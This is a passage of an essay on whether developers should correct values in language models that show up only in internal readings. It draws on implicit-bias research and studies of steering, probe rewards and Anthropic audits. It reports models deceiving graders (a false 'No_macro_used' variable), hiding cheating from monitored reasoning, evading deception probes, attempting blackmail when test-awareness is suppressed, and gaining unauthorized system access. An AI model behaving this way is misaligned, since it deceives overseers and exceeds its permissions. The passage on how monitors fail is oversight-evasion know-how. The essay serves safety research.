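Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, meaning whether a procedure changed behavior by changing the implicit association. If it did, changes in the score should account for changes in behavior. In the 63 samples with enough data, they found no sign of this. They suggest that an implicit association may be a "scar" left by a society that keeps pairing certain ideas. On that view, a high score reflects the person's surroundings, and lowering it would do little to change how the person behaves.

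This is only one of their explanations. Noisy tests can hide a real causal link, and many of the experiments measured behavior with a single act, such as how far someone sat from a Black stranger. The participants were mostly students, and only 17 of the 571 samples had a procedure lasting more than one session. The result also doesn't hold for every kind of attitude. When experimenters gave people new opinions about invented policies, changes in implicit attitudes did account for changes in stated ones, even five days later. New attitudes may be easier to trace than ones people have absorbed over a lifetime, much as planted aims may be easier to find in a model than aims it acquired by accident.

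Still, a course's effect on test scores was no good reason to think that it had changed how people treated one another. Forscher and colleagues cite another series of studies in which nine procedures lowered scores immediately, but the effect mostly or entirely disappeared within days. Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior* quotes Forscher as saying that the research, in its current state, should not guide public policy.

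### Responsibility without blame

Philosophers have asked whether people are responsible for biases they never chose and may not know they have. In *Implicit Bias, Stereotype Threat, and Women in Philosophy* (2013), Jennifer Saul argues that nobody should be blamed for a bias they are wholly unaware of and have only because they live in a sexist culture. She adds that people who learn about such a bias can't immediately control it.

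Neil Levy reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Implicit Bias and Moral Responsibility* (2017). He argues that implicit attitudes respond to reasons less consistently than ordinary beliefs do. Someone who learns that a rumor is false will usually stop believing it, but a person can accept every argument for equality and still be quicker to pair Black faces with bad words. Levy concludes that people don't have enough control over the biased aspects of their actions to be responsible for them, and that implicit attitudes are too poorly connected with the rest of a person's outlook to count fully as that person's own.

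Jules Holroyd is less forgiving in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* (2012), which points out that people are responsible for many things they can't change at will. An impatient person can't become patient just by deciding to, but can take steps that make outbursts less likely. People can also learn from published research that they are probably biased, even if they can't detect it by introspection.

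The experiments on changing scores weaken part of Holroyd's case, because people have little long-term control over an attitude if no known method changes it for long. But they can still control their conduct. For example, a manager who can't get rid of an association can remove names from job applications before reading them.

Someone may therefore have a duty to deal with an attitude without being to blame for having it. Saul allows for this, since she thinks people can be blamed if they learn that they are likely to be biased and do nothing. Similarly, a driver whose brakes wear out without warning is not at fault, but once a mechanic reports the wear, the driver must repair the brakes or stay off the road. That duty depends on a trustworthy report and a repair that works. An IAT score is a poor measure of any one person's bias, and lowering the score is not proven to correct it, so the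 duty is mainly to guard against biased decisions.

With a model, the developer would have the duty, and can fulfill it without deciding whether the model is responsible for anything. The driver's two conditions still apply.

### What a developer can test that a psychologist cannot

A developer who corrects a model because of one reading of its internals is like an employer who rejects an applicant over one IAT. But the developer can check the reading far more thoroughly, because each repeat can start from an identical copy of the model. People who retake a test remember it, get better at it or arrive in a different mood.

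Averaging repeated readings reduces random error. If single readings correlate at r, the averages of two sets of k readings should correlate at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single reading has a reliability of r = 0.50, as in the IAT, averaging ten readings gives R = 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Running the same text through the same model ten times would not help, because the activations would be practically identical. The developer has to vary the wording, the subject and the character the model plays. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the readings share, such as the error from a probe that responds to any mention of deception.

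Developers can also test causes more directly than psychologists, who can't remove an association and instead show people pictures, hoping that nothing else changes. A developer can subtract a representation from one copy of a model, subtract a random direction of the same size from a second, leave a third unchanged and give all three the same tasks. If only the first copy behaves differently, the representation probably affects the model's behavior. Without such a comparison, a developer who retrains a model until a probe no longer detects the representation could repeat the mistake of the bias courses.

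This experiment has a serious gap for values found only in a model's internals. If the model has never acted on the value, all three copies may behave well, and the developer can't tell whether the subtraction removed a danger or a harmless remnant. The comparison is informative only under conditions that make the unaltered copy behave badly, and then the value no longer appears only in the internals.

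Finding out how well readings predict conduct is also harder for AI models, because it requires many models whose readings were recorded before their behavior was known. Kurdi and colleagues had data from tens of thousands of people and still could not settle how well implicit bias tests predict behavior. Developers have far fewer models, and many are versions of one another, so those aren't independent cases.

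The argument that small effects add up is stronger for a model than for most people, because one model may hold millions of conversations. But that volume also makes a small tendency easier to detect in the model's behavior. If a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 conversations, a test of 100,000 similar conversations should contain about 100 examples, provided someone can recognize them.

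## What correction does to a model

A correction can lower a model's score on a test for a value without reliably changing its behavior, just as bias courses lowered people's scores on bias tests without reliably changing their conduct. It can also weaken the targeted trait but damage something else. Developers have four main ways to correct a value. They can subtract a direction linked to the value from the activations while the model runs, add that direction during fine-tuning, change the training data, or train the model with a probe's score as a reward. Only the first method leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the developer switches it off.

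### Computing a direction for a trait

Before developers can add or subtract a trait, they need a direction that stands for it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to compute one in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They applied it to malice, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of the truth) and hallucination (stating invented claims as fact). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow the same procedure:

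1. A model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, under instructions to show it. A second model keeps only the answers that do.
2. The researchers collect answers that show the opposite in the same way.
3. They run both sets through the model they want to correct and average its activations over all the tokens in each set.
4. They subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the persona vector, v:

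v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

If the average activation is (3, 1, 0) with the trait and (1, 2, 0) without it, the vector v is the difference, (2, −1, 0). Each layer has its own vector, and researchers choose which layers to use.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes a vector for altruism by averaging the differences within pairs of answers, one altruistic and one not. If both answers in a pair respond to the same question, a difference in subject matter can't end up in the vector by accident.

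The procedure works only for traits that someone can name and the model can act out on request. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that extracting a direction failed for some traits, but that a vector from a related fine-tuned model could replace the missing direction. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the trait.

### Subtracting the trait while the model runs

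To subtract a trait, the developer replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h − c·v

where c sets the strength. With v = (2, −1, 0) and c = 0.5, the activation (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1.5, 0). Its dot product with v falls from 3 to 0.5. But the developer subtracts the same amount from every activation, including those with no trace of the trait. The activation (1, 2, 0) has a dot product of 0 to begin with and −2.5 afterward, which may be further in the opposite direction than the model ever goes on its own.

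Subtracting a trait's vector often works well on the trait itself. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from three open models. In five of the six cases, the trait fell below 6% and the answers stayed coherent. In the sixth, hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength.

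Correction did more damage when a model had just learned something. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. To a model, a true statement it has never seen resembles an invented one, so learning new facts may also train it to make claims it has little basis for. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector strongly enough to bring made-up claims down to their original level cut that accuracy to 37%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

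MMLU can miss serious damage, too. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering toward common behaviors degraded a model's text gradually, while steering toward behavior far from its usual output made the text collapse quickly. MMLU scores often failed to reveal the collapse, perhaps because a model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer write a coherent page. A developer correcting a value that a model has never shown may also be pushing it far from its usual output, and should read long samples of its writing as well as its scores.

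Testing two corrections separately doesn't show that they are safe together. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that steering with two traits at once could cause destructive interference, though only when each trait responded to steering on its own.

### Adding the trait during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which reverses the procedure. While fine-tuning a model on data that might teach it a bad trait, the developer adds the trait's vector to the activations:

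h̃ = h + ε·v

Here ε sets the strength, and the developer stops adding the vector after training. The idea is that fine-tuning changes the weights only as much as needed to reproduce the examples, so if the vector already makes the model malicious, the weights don't need to change to produce that malice. Similarly, someone who practices throwing with the wind behind them learns to use less force, and their throws fall short once the wind drops.

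In the experiment with new facts, this method worked much better than subtraction. It reduced hallucination to its original level, while the model kept 79% accuracy on the facts and its full MMLU score.

Grant and colleagues tested the method on training answers written to be cruel and manipulative. Another model rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. On moderately evil data, the score was 34.3 without the method and 1.3 with it. On the most extreme data, it was 91.7 without the method and 33.3 with it. Adding the sycophancy vector or a random vector of the same length barely helped, so the model wasn't just learning to misbehave whenever something unusual was in its activations.

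To find out why the method works, the researchers measured which way training pushes the activations:

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

L is the model's prediction error on the training text, and −∂L/∂h is the change in the activation that would reduce the error fastest. Training pushes the model toward the trait if C is positive and away from it if C is negative. C was positive during ordinary training on the evil data and negative with the vector added. Forcing the sign one way or the other changed how much of the trait the model acquired, but removing the push only weakened the protection and did not eliminate it. At strengths that worked, the added vector could also increase the prediction error, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that it supplies the change in activation that would reduce error on the examples. No one can yet fully explain why the method works as well as it does.

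The method can also stop a model from learning harmless things. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to write in capitals. The share of its output in capitals fell from 99.4% without protection to 50.8% at the standard strength. Higher strengths blocked nearly all of the malice, but also most of the capitals. A developer can't count on the method to separate a bad trait from whatever else the same examples teach.

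Preventative steering reduced a trait the model already had, which is the more relevant result for correcting a finished model. After further training on moderately evil data, a moderately evil model scored 2.1 with the vector, about 28 points lower than without it. But some of the malice that remained was tied to the instructions the model had received in training, and most of it disappeared when the researchers tested the model under different instructions. A developer who tested only under new instructions would therefore overestimate how well the correction had worked.

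### An audit of refusals

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved MMLU scores. In an audit published in November 2026, Tang and colleagues asked whether the method also preserved a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data showing hallucination or sycophancy while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then gave the models harmful requests from three standard safety tests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest.

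The table compares strength 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning, with strength 3. The middle column gives the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded, so lower is safer. Before steering, the models showed the trait at rates between 89% and 100%.

| Model and trait | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | Trait remaining at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
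| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. MMLU and coherence hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would have seen a weak correction and missed the large change in refusals, which happened to be an improvement. With the sycophancy vector in Llama, the HarmBench score got slightly worse, but the difference was under four points and each figure comes from a single run, so it could be noise.

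The safety tests also gave conflicting results, so a developer could honestly report success or failure depending on which test they chose. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy left the HarmBench figure unchanged, improved the StrongREJECT figure from 67% to 61%, and raised compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Steering against hallucination brought the same model's HarmBench figure close to zero, but the model still complied with roughly 40% of XSTest's unsafe requests.

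Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement under the hallucination vector came from preventing damage from the fine-tuning. Llama gave in to 61% of the HarmBench attacks after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, against 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. So the choice of training data affected safety more than most of the steering did.

### Changing the data

The most direct way to correct a value is to fix the data that produced it, if the developer can find that data. Removing bad examples keeps the next version of a model from forming the trait, but a model that has already learned from them needs further training. The method of He and colleagues, which pairs the trigger with correct answers, works only if the developer knows the trigger, and an auditor who has only an internal reading usually doesn't.

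Developers can also keep the bad examples but add an instruction to each one that asks for the bad trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. This is called inoculation prompting. When the instruction asks for cruelty, a cruel answer is obedient, so training on it puts less pressure on the model to become cruel in general. Grant and colleagues found that these instructions made the training text easier for the model to predict, which fits that explanation. Adding random sentences or neutral instructions instead gave almost no protection.

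When one of three instructions was chosen at random for each example, the evil score after training on the most extreme data was 31.6, close to the result for preventative steering. Using the same instruction throughout worked better. In a test on sycophancy, the average score was 5.6 with a single instruction, 41.1 with three and 94.1 with none.

Inoculation was much less effective against a trait the model already had. On average, a single instruction lowered a moderately evil model's score of 34.3 by only 8.7 points. An auditor who finds a hostile value in a finished model may therefore have to ask the developer to repeat the training from an earlier copy, which is expensive for a large model.

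Changing the data has an advantage over the other methods because the developer can do it without the probe that found the value. A lower reading from that probe afterward is therefore evidence that something has changed. The evidence is weaker if the developer keeps changing the data until the probe no longer detects the value, because that selects a model for its low score.

### Rewarding a model with a probe's score

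A probe's score can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Probes are faster and cheaper than human judges, so they can score every answer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes this way to reduce hallucination in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They estimated that computing the rewards cost about $3,800, while using a large model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

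To build the probes, the researchers had Gemma write long answers to factual questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, look up the claims on the web. One probe learned to detect factual claims from Gemma's activations, and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and their scores were used as the reward.

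The full system, in which probes monitor the model as it writes and select the best of 32 attempts at each repair, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from the model making fewer mistakes in the rest of an answer after repairs were inserted into it, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The remaining 10 came from the trained model being more accurate without any help, and only this part counts as a change in the model. With the same monitoring and inserted repairs, the untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations.

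The monitoring caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and about 15% of the claims it flagged were not hallucinations. Of the hallucinations caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and left 42% unresolved.

Prasad and colleagues took several precautions to keep the model from earning rewards without becoming more truthful. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore not raise its score by changing its own activations, only by writing something different. The total reward was also a product:

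reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scored the first two factors. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a clear, relevant correction might score 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A garbled one that happened to score well on the probe would get 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95, or less than 0.09. The researchers also set a target ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it and the model might otherwise have learned to retract almost every time.

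After training, the researchers checked whether the improvement was real and whether it had side effects. The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not become more accurate by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons judged by Gemini, the new model's answers beat the original's 50.9% of the time, close to even. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The reward probes worked as well on the new model's activations as on the original's.

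These checks are thorough, but they relied on Gemini being able to look up whether a claim was false. There is nowhere to look up whether a model secretly wishes its users harm. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that longer training might teach a model to get around the probes.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Using a probe as a reward breaks Mowshowitz's rule that developers should train only on a model's final output. His reason is that developers use interpretability tools to discover misbehavior. If they train a model until a tool stops detecting misbehavior, they can no longer tell from a clean result that the model is safe.

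Suppose a probe correctly flags 100 models as having a hostile value, and developers train each model until the probe no longer flags it. If the training removed the value from 70 models and only changed how the other 30 represent it, the probe can't distinguish the 30 that still have the value from the 70 that don't.

Google has reported something close to this with a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that was analyzed to estimate the effects of training directly on the reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating cases that the model did not mention rose from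 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cases also rose by 26%, then for every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning led the model to mention its cheating less. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but Google could also examine the solutions and found that it wasn't.

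Written reasoning is something a model produces word by word, so the result may not carry over in full to probes of activations. But researchers have found that a penalized probe can also stop responding while the behavior continues. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, observed this in a programming environment where models were tempted to cheat on tests. They also found conditions under which training against a deception probe produced honest models. Training of this kind maximizes a total such as

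task score − α × (probe score) − β × (distance from the original model)

where the last term measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those it gave before training. When both penalties were strong enough, honest models could result. With weaker ones, the model could learn to deceive in ways that the probe missed. The same study found that a model's representations can drift during ordinary training, without any penalty on the probe, until the probe no longer recognizes deception. Keeping a probe out of training is therefore no guarantee that it will go on working, and developers need to retest it on known examples.

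Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the course of AI, proposes a less strict rule than Mowshowitz's. Developers may train on some measures of good behavior if they keep others, and anything similar to those, out of training. In the example of the 100 models, suppose a second detector catches 24 of the 30 that still have the value. That leaves 76 unflagged models, of which 6, or 8%, are hostile. If the second detector shares most of the first one's blind spots and catches only 3, then 27 of the 97 unflagged models, or 28%, are hostile. The rule works better the more the two detectors differ, but developers rarely know how much they do.

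Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested what happens to detectors that are not used in training. A small version of Gemma without safety training wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then trained the model to prefer the reply a probe scored as least toxic over the one it scored as most toxic. For comparison, they repeated the training with scores from a classifier that read only the text.

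Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% after training on the probe and to 11% after training on the classifier. Probes kept out of training still detected toxicity afterward, with an AUROC of 0.94 in the probe-trained model and 0.87 in the classifier-trained model. New probes built for the trained models scored 0.93 and 0.77, respectively. So training on the output, which Mowshowitz allows, harmed the detectors more than training on the internals. This result comes from one run of a small model, tested on 100 prompts, and may not hold for deception, but it suggests that keeping training away from internals is not enough to protect the detectors.

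In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers always train on some imperfect stand-in for what they want. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Some things may be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts much of this and asks which measures developers should train on and which to save for evaluation. It also describes the researcher John Wentworth's opposite view that even training on outputs rewards bad behavior that looks good. Wentworth's position is hard to follow in practice, since nearly all current training methods use judgments of outputs, but it shows that Mowshowitz's distinction between outputs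 and internals needs its own justification.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends such training for systems built more like a human brain, which in his view stores beliefs and desires separately. He agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, at least until interpretability tools can detect bad thoughts wherever they occur. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn their beliefs into a reward. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what people want but doesn't directly change the beliefs it is based on, and so doesn't directly teach the brain to hide them. Even so, if such a system happened to find a deceptive plan that the detector missed, it would be rewarded for the plan and might repeat it. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires in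 this way, so the argument gives little support to training them against probes today.

### When the detector is the only evidence

All of these studies had a way to check the correction without relying on the detector. Prasad and colleagues could look up facts, Wehner and Fritz had a classifier to assess the replies, and Google could examine the solutions. No such check exists for a value that has never appeared in a model's statements or actions. The detector's reading is the only reason to think the value exists, and a fall in that reading would be the only sign that the correction had worked. But if a developer trains the model to lower the reading, a fall no longer shows whether the value is gone.

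Chen and Arditi's experiments contain a small example of this difficulty. They applied preventative steering during training on ordinary medical data, which does not make models malicious. The malice score was near zero before and after the steering. The score would look the same whether the steering had removed a faint tendency toward malice or there had been none to remove.

A developer could train a new probe after the correction to see whether it finds the value again, but a positive result would be hard to interpret. A harmless model still needs to recognize cruelty, so a new probe for cruelty should succeed on it. Wehner and Fritz welcomed the fact that toxicity remained easy to detect in their corrected models, because monitoring could continue. The developer wants a detector that still works and gives a low reading when the model is responding as itself. Confirming that the detector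 still works requires examples in which the value is certainly present, and no such examples exist for a value found only in the model's internals.

A developer could test the old probe by fine-tuning a copy of the corrected model to show the value openly. If the probe doesn't respond to the copy, its low reading on the corrected model is little evidence that the value is gone. If it does respond, it can still detect the open form of the value, though perhaps not the form the auditor found.

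The developer could also first test the correction on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden aim that affects its behavior under known conditions. The developer would apply the same method at the same strength, then check whether the model still misbehaves under those conditions. This would reveal whether the method only lowers the readings from the model's internals without changing its behavior. The test would be weaker evidence about the real model, whose value may have formed differently and may be easier or harder to remove.

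Whichever method they choose, developers should keep the uncorrected version. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that companies run their evaluations on the model as it was before any training on interpretability tools, and make that version as widely available as the new one. Releasing a model that an auditor suspects of hostility would be reckless, but the company could let outside researchers study it under supervision. These researchers would bring tools that were not used in the correction, and they might find the situation in which the old model acts on the value. The company could then test the corrected model in the same situation to see whether the correction had worked.

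## How developers have used internal evidence

Some developers already examine the internals of their models before release, and a few have published what they found and what they did next. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, so they describe one company's practice rather than the industry's.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or other languages. The replies showed the fault but not its cause. During Anthropic's audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder, and its explanations repeatedly suggested that the user's real first language was not English.

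One user's mention of vodka did not seem to cause the model's reply in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted the languages named in the explanations for five conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The explanations named the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it and hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the tool was not just mentioning languages at random.

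The model fixated on a language on very little evidence, so the researchers suspected that its training data contained prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. They later found such pairs. A model trained on them would do better if it could guess a prompt's original language from faint traces in the English.

The evidence was not only in the model's internals, since the replies were there to read, and a belief about a user's first language isn't a value. The researchers used the reading to work out what to look for. Once they had the examples, the case for repairing them no longer depended on the autoencoder, because answering an English question in Russian is a mistake whatever the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the discovery but not what Anthropic did with the data. The obvious repair would be to remove the mismatched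 pairs or restore the original prompts.

The researchers also used the same method to investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes kept answering 48 to a mathematics problem when its own working kept arriving at 24. They already suspected that the model had memorized problems with wrong answers attached, and the explanations helped them trace the behavior to its training data.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

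A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Developers usually notice this only when the model writes down its suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect a test without saying so. They used seven safety tests and nine tests of ability, with real conversations and coding sessions for comparison, and treated each transcript as follows:

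1. They picked 50 tokens at random from the model's replies.
2. The autoencoder wrote an explanation of the activation at each of those tokens.
3. Another model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. When two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand, they agreed with it 97% of the time.
4. The transcript counted as "aware" if any of its 50 explanations did.

On 10 of the 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Among the company's own coding sessions, 4% counted as aware.

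The researchers treat that 4% as a rough noise level, but it comes from two transcripts out of 50. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and a test that scores only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use at all. The counting rule also magnifies small errors. If the method wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, the share of transcripts with at least one false flag would be

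1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. Sampling can cause misses too. If a suspicion were readable at only 1% of a reply's tokens, 50 random tokens would miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Something like this seems to have happened on a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where the model stated its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. Even explanations taken right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to compare one test with another, and not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

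It is also unclear how many of the explanations counted as aware showed suspicion. One described the model as working through a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of hard science problems), but a model could recognize that style without suspecting that anyone is watching. The explanations from the blackmail test are more convincing evidence of suspicion, since one of them described the situation as a scenario constructed to manipulate the model.

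To check their measure, the researchers steered the model. They computed a direction by comparing its activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a matched prompt that did not. On all six tests they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, even on tests where the model never said it was suspicious. This shows that the measure responds to something in the model, though the direction might make the topic of testing more prominent without changing what the model believes.

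On the seven tests where the model wrote nothing about its suspicion, the evidence came only from its internals, though it concerned a belief and not a value. Anthropic published the finding and planned similar checks for future audits. The paper reports no attempt to train the suspicion out of the model. Retraining until the explanations stopped mentioning tests would have made the detector unreliable, and writing more realistic tests addresses the problem more directly.

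### Suppressing the suspicion to see what changes

Developers can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested to investigate how it behaves without that suspicion. Measuring the suspicion, even perfectly, would not reveal that behavior. Developers make the edit only for the experiment and don't change the weights of the model that customers use.

In the workspace study's blackmail scenario, Anthropic removed internal patterns associated with being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The true rate was probably below about 2% before the edit and between about 4% and 12% afterward, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

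The model usually wrote down its suspicion, so the suspicion was not found only in its internals. The tendency to blackmail comes closer, since the unedited model never acted on it in this test. But the researchers discovered it from the edited model's behavior, and no reading of the model's internals had identified it as a value beforehand. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, offers some outside evidence for this tendency. It attributes blackmail by Claude models to their earliest training, on large collections of text, which later training did not fully counteract. If that is right, a leftover tendency in Sonnet 4.5 would be unsurprising.

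The Opus 4.6 audit included a similar exercise with nine safety tests. On six of them, the model showed almost no spoken or unspoken awareness of being tested, so there was little to suppress. On the other three, stronger steering steadily lowered both kinds of awareness. These results show that steering can reduce awareness of being tested, but not whether the model behaved worse.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, uses Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 to suppress evaluation awareness as its motivating example. The team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that interpretability might help solve directly.

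A developer needs much less justification to steer a model in a test than to steer a released one. If the developer has misread the model's internals, the test wastes some computing time and shows that a certain edit does nothing useful. If the steered model misbehaves, the developer has its behavior to examine as well as its internals. Whether that behavior justifies a permanent correction depends on whether the edited state resembles one that could arise in use. For example, making the model believe it is dealing with real people is a realistic test if the edit changes little else.

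### A variable written for the grader

Claude Mythos Preview provides the clearest published example of an unspoken motive. During training, the model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script.

Nothing the model wrote explained the variable. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's explanations described it as a trick to mislead whoever or whatever graded the task. Without those explanations, a reader might have wondered whether the line was left over from an earlier draft that really had no macro.

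The value would be something like a willingness to deceive graders. It was not found only in the model's internals, because the model had also broken an instruction and written a false statement about it. The visible evidence and the reading of the internals support each other, since the false variable is just what a model trying to fool a careless grader would write. The experiment with odd and even numbers, in which an unspoken reward appeared to sway Opus 4.6's answer, offers weaker support. It involved a different model in an artificial setting, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the result through Anthropic's public service.

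Anthropic disclosed the case in the model's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Its main remedies for misconduct of this general kind are changes to the training process. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened the training tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating and fixed many problems. It admits that the screening missed some and that the model trained on them. If the model learned to write for the grader from a loophole, closing that loophole keeps the next model from learning the behavior there, and a developer can confirm that the loophole exists without knowing anything about the model's activations.

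### What followed visible misconduct

Anthropic's response to the cyberattacks its models carried out in 2026 is a useful comparison because it started from the models' actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

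Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth in transcripts this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million. It first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

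*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes Anthropic made within weeks of disclosing the first three incidents. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The need for change was clear without evidence from the models' internals, though Anthropic's interpretability researchers helped investigate why the models had acted as they did.

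In none of these cases did Anthropic change a model's values because of internal evidence alone. The internal readings led to a search of training data, further experiments and publication. Developers may have made such corrections without publishing them, since companies choose which case studies to publish and Anthropic removes some passages from the public versions of its risk reports. But advocates of correcting values that appear only in a model's internals have no published precedent here to cite, and no record of how such a correction turned out.

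### Internal evidence as reassurance

Developers also use internal evidence when they find nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations. It rests this on three claims, none of which Anthropic considers sufficient by itself:

- Models trained by the company's current methods are unlikely to acquire such goals.
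- An assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use and testing by outsiders.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from an assessment of that kind.

The third claim matters most for a value that never shows in a model's behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide that getting caught was too risky, and so never act on its goals, or act on them only in ways that went unnoticed for months. Good behavior would then not prove that the model had good values. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect earlier, clumsier failures to have revealed the problem. It says the "limited amount" of interpretability work it has done on recent models is also reassuring.

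The word "limited" is appropriate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and has a tool that finds such an aim 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance becomes

(0.02 × 0.85) / (0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98) ≈ 0.017

So a clean result lowers the estimate only from 2% to 1.7%. The 15% figure is the best result from AI agents that searched for one planted aim without access to the training data, and a full audit may do much better. Still, a developer who counts a clean result in favor of release should be ready to explain why a suspicious result would not count against release.

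### What Anthropic's definition of misalignment covers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a definition that bears directly on internals-only findings. It treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

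1. A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow.
2. It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.
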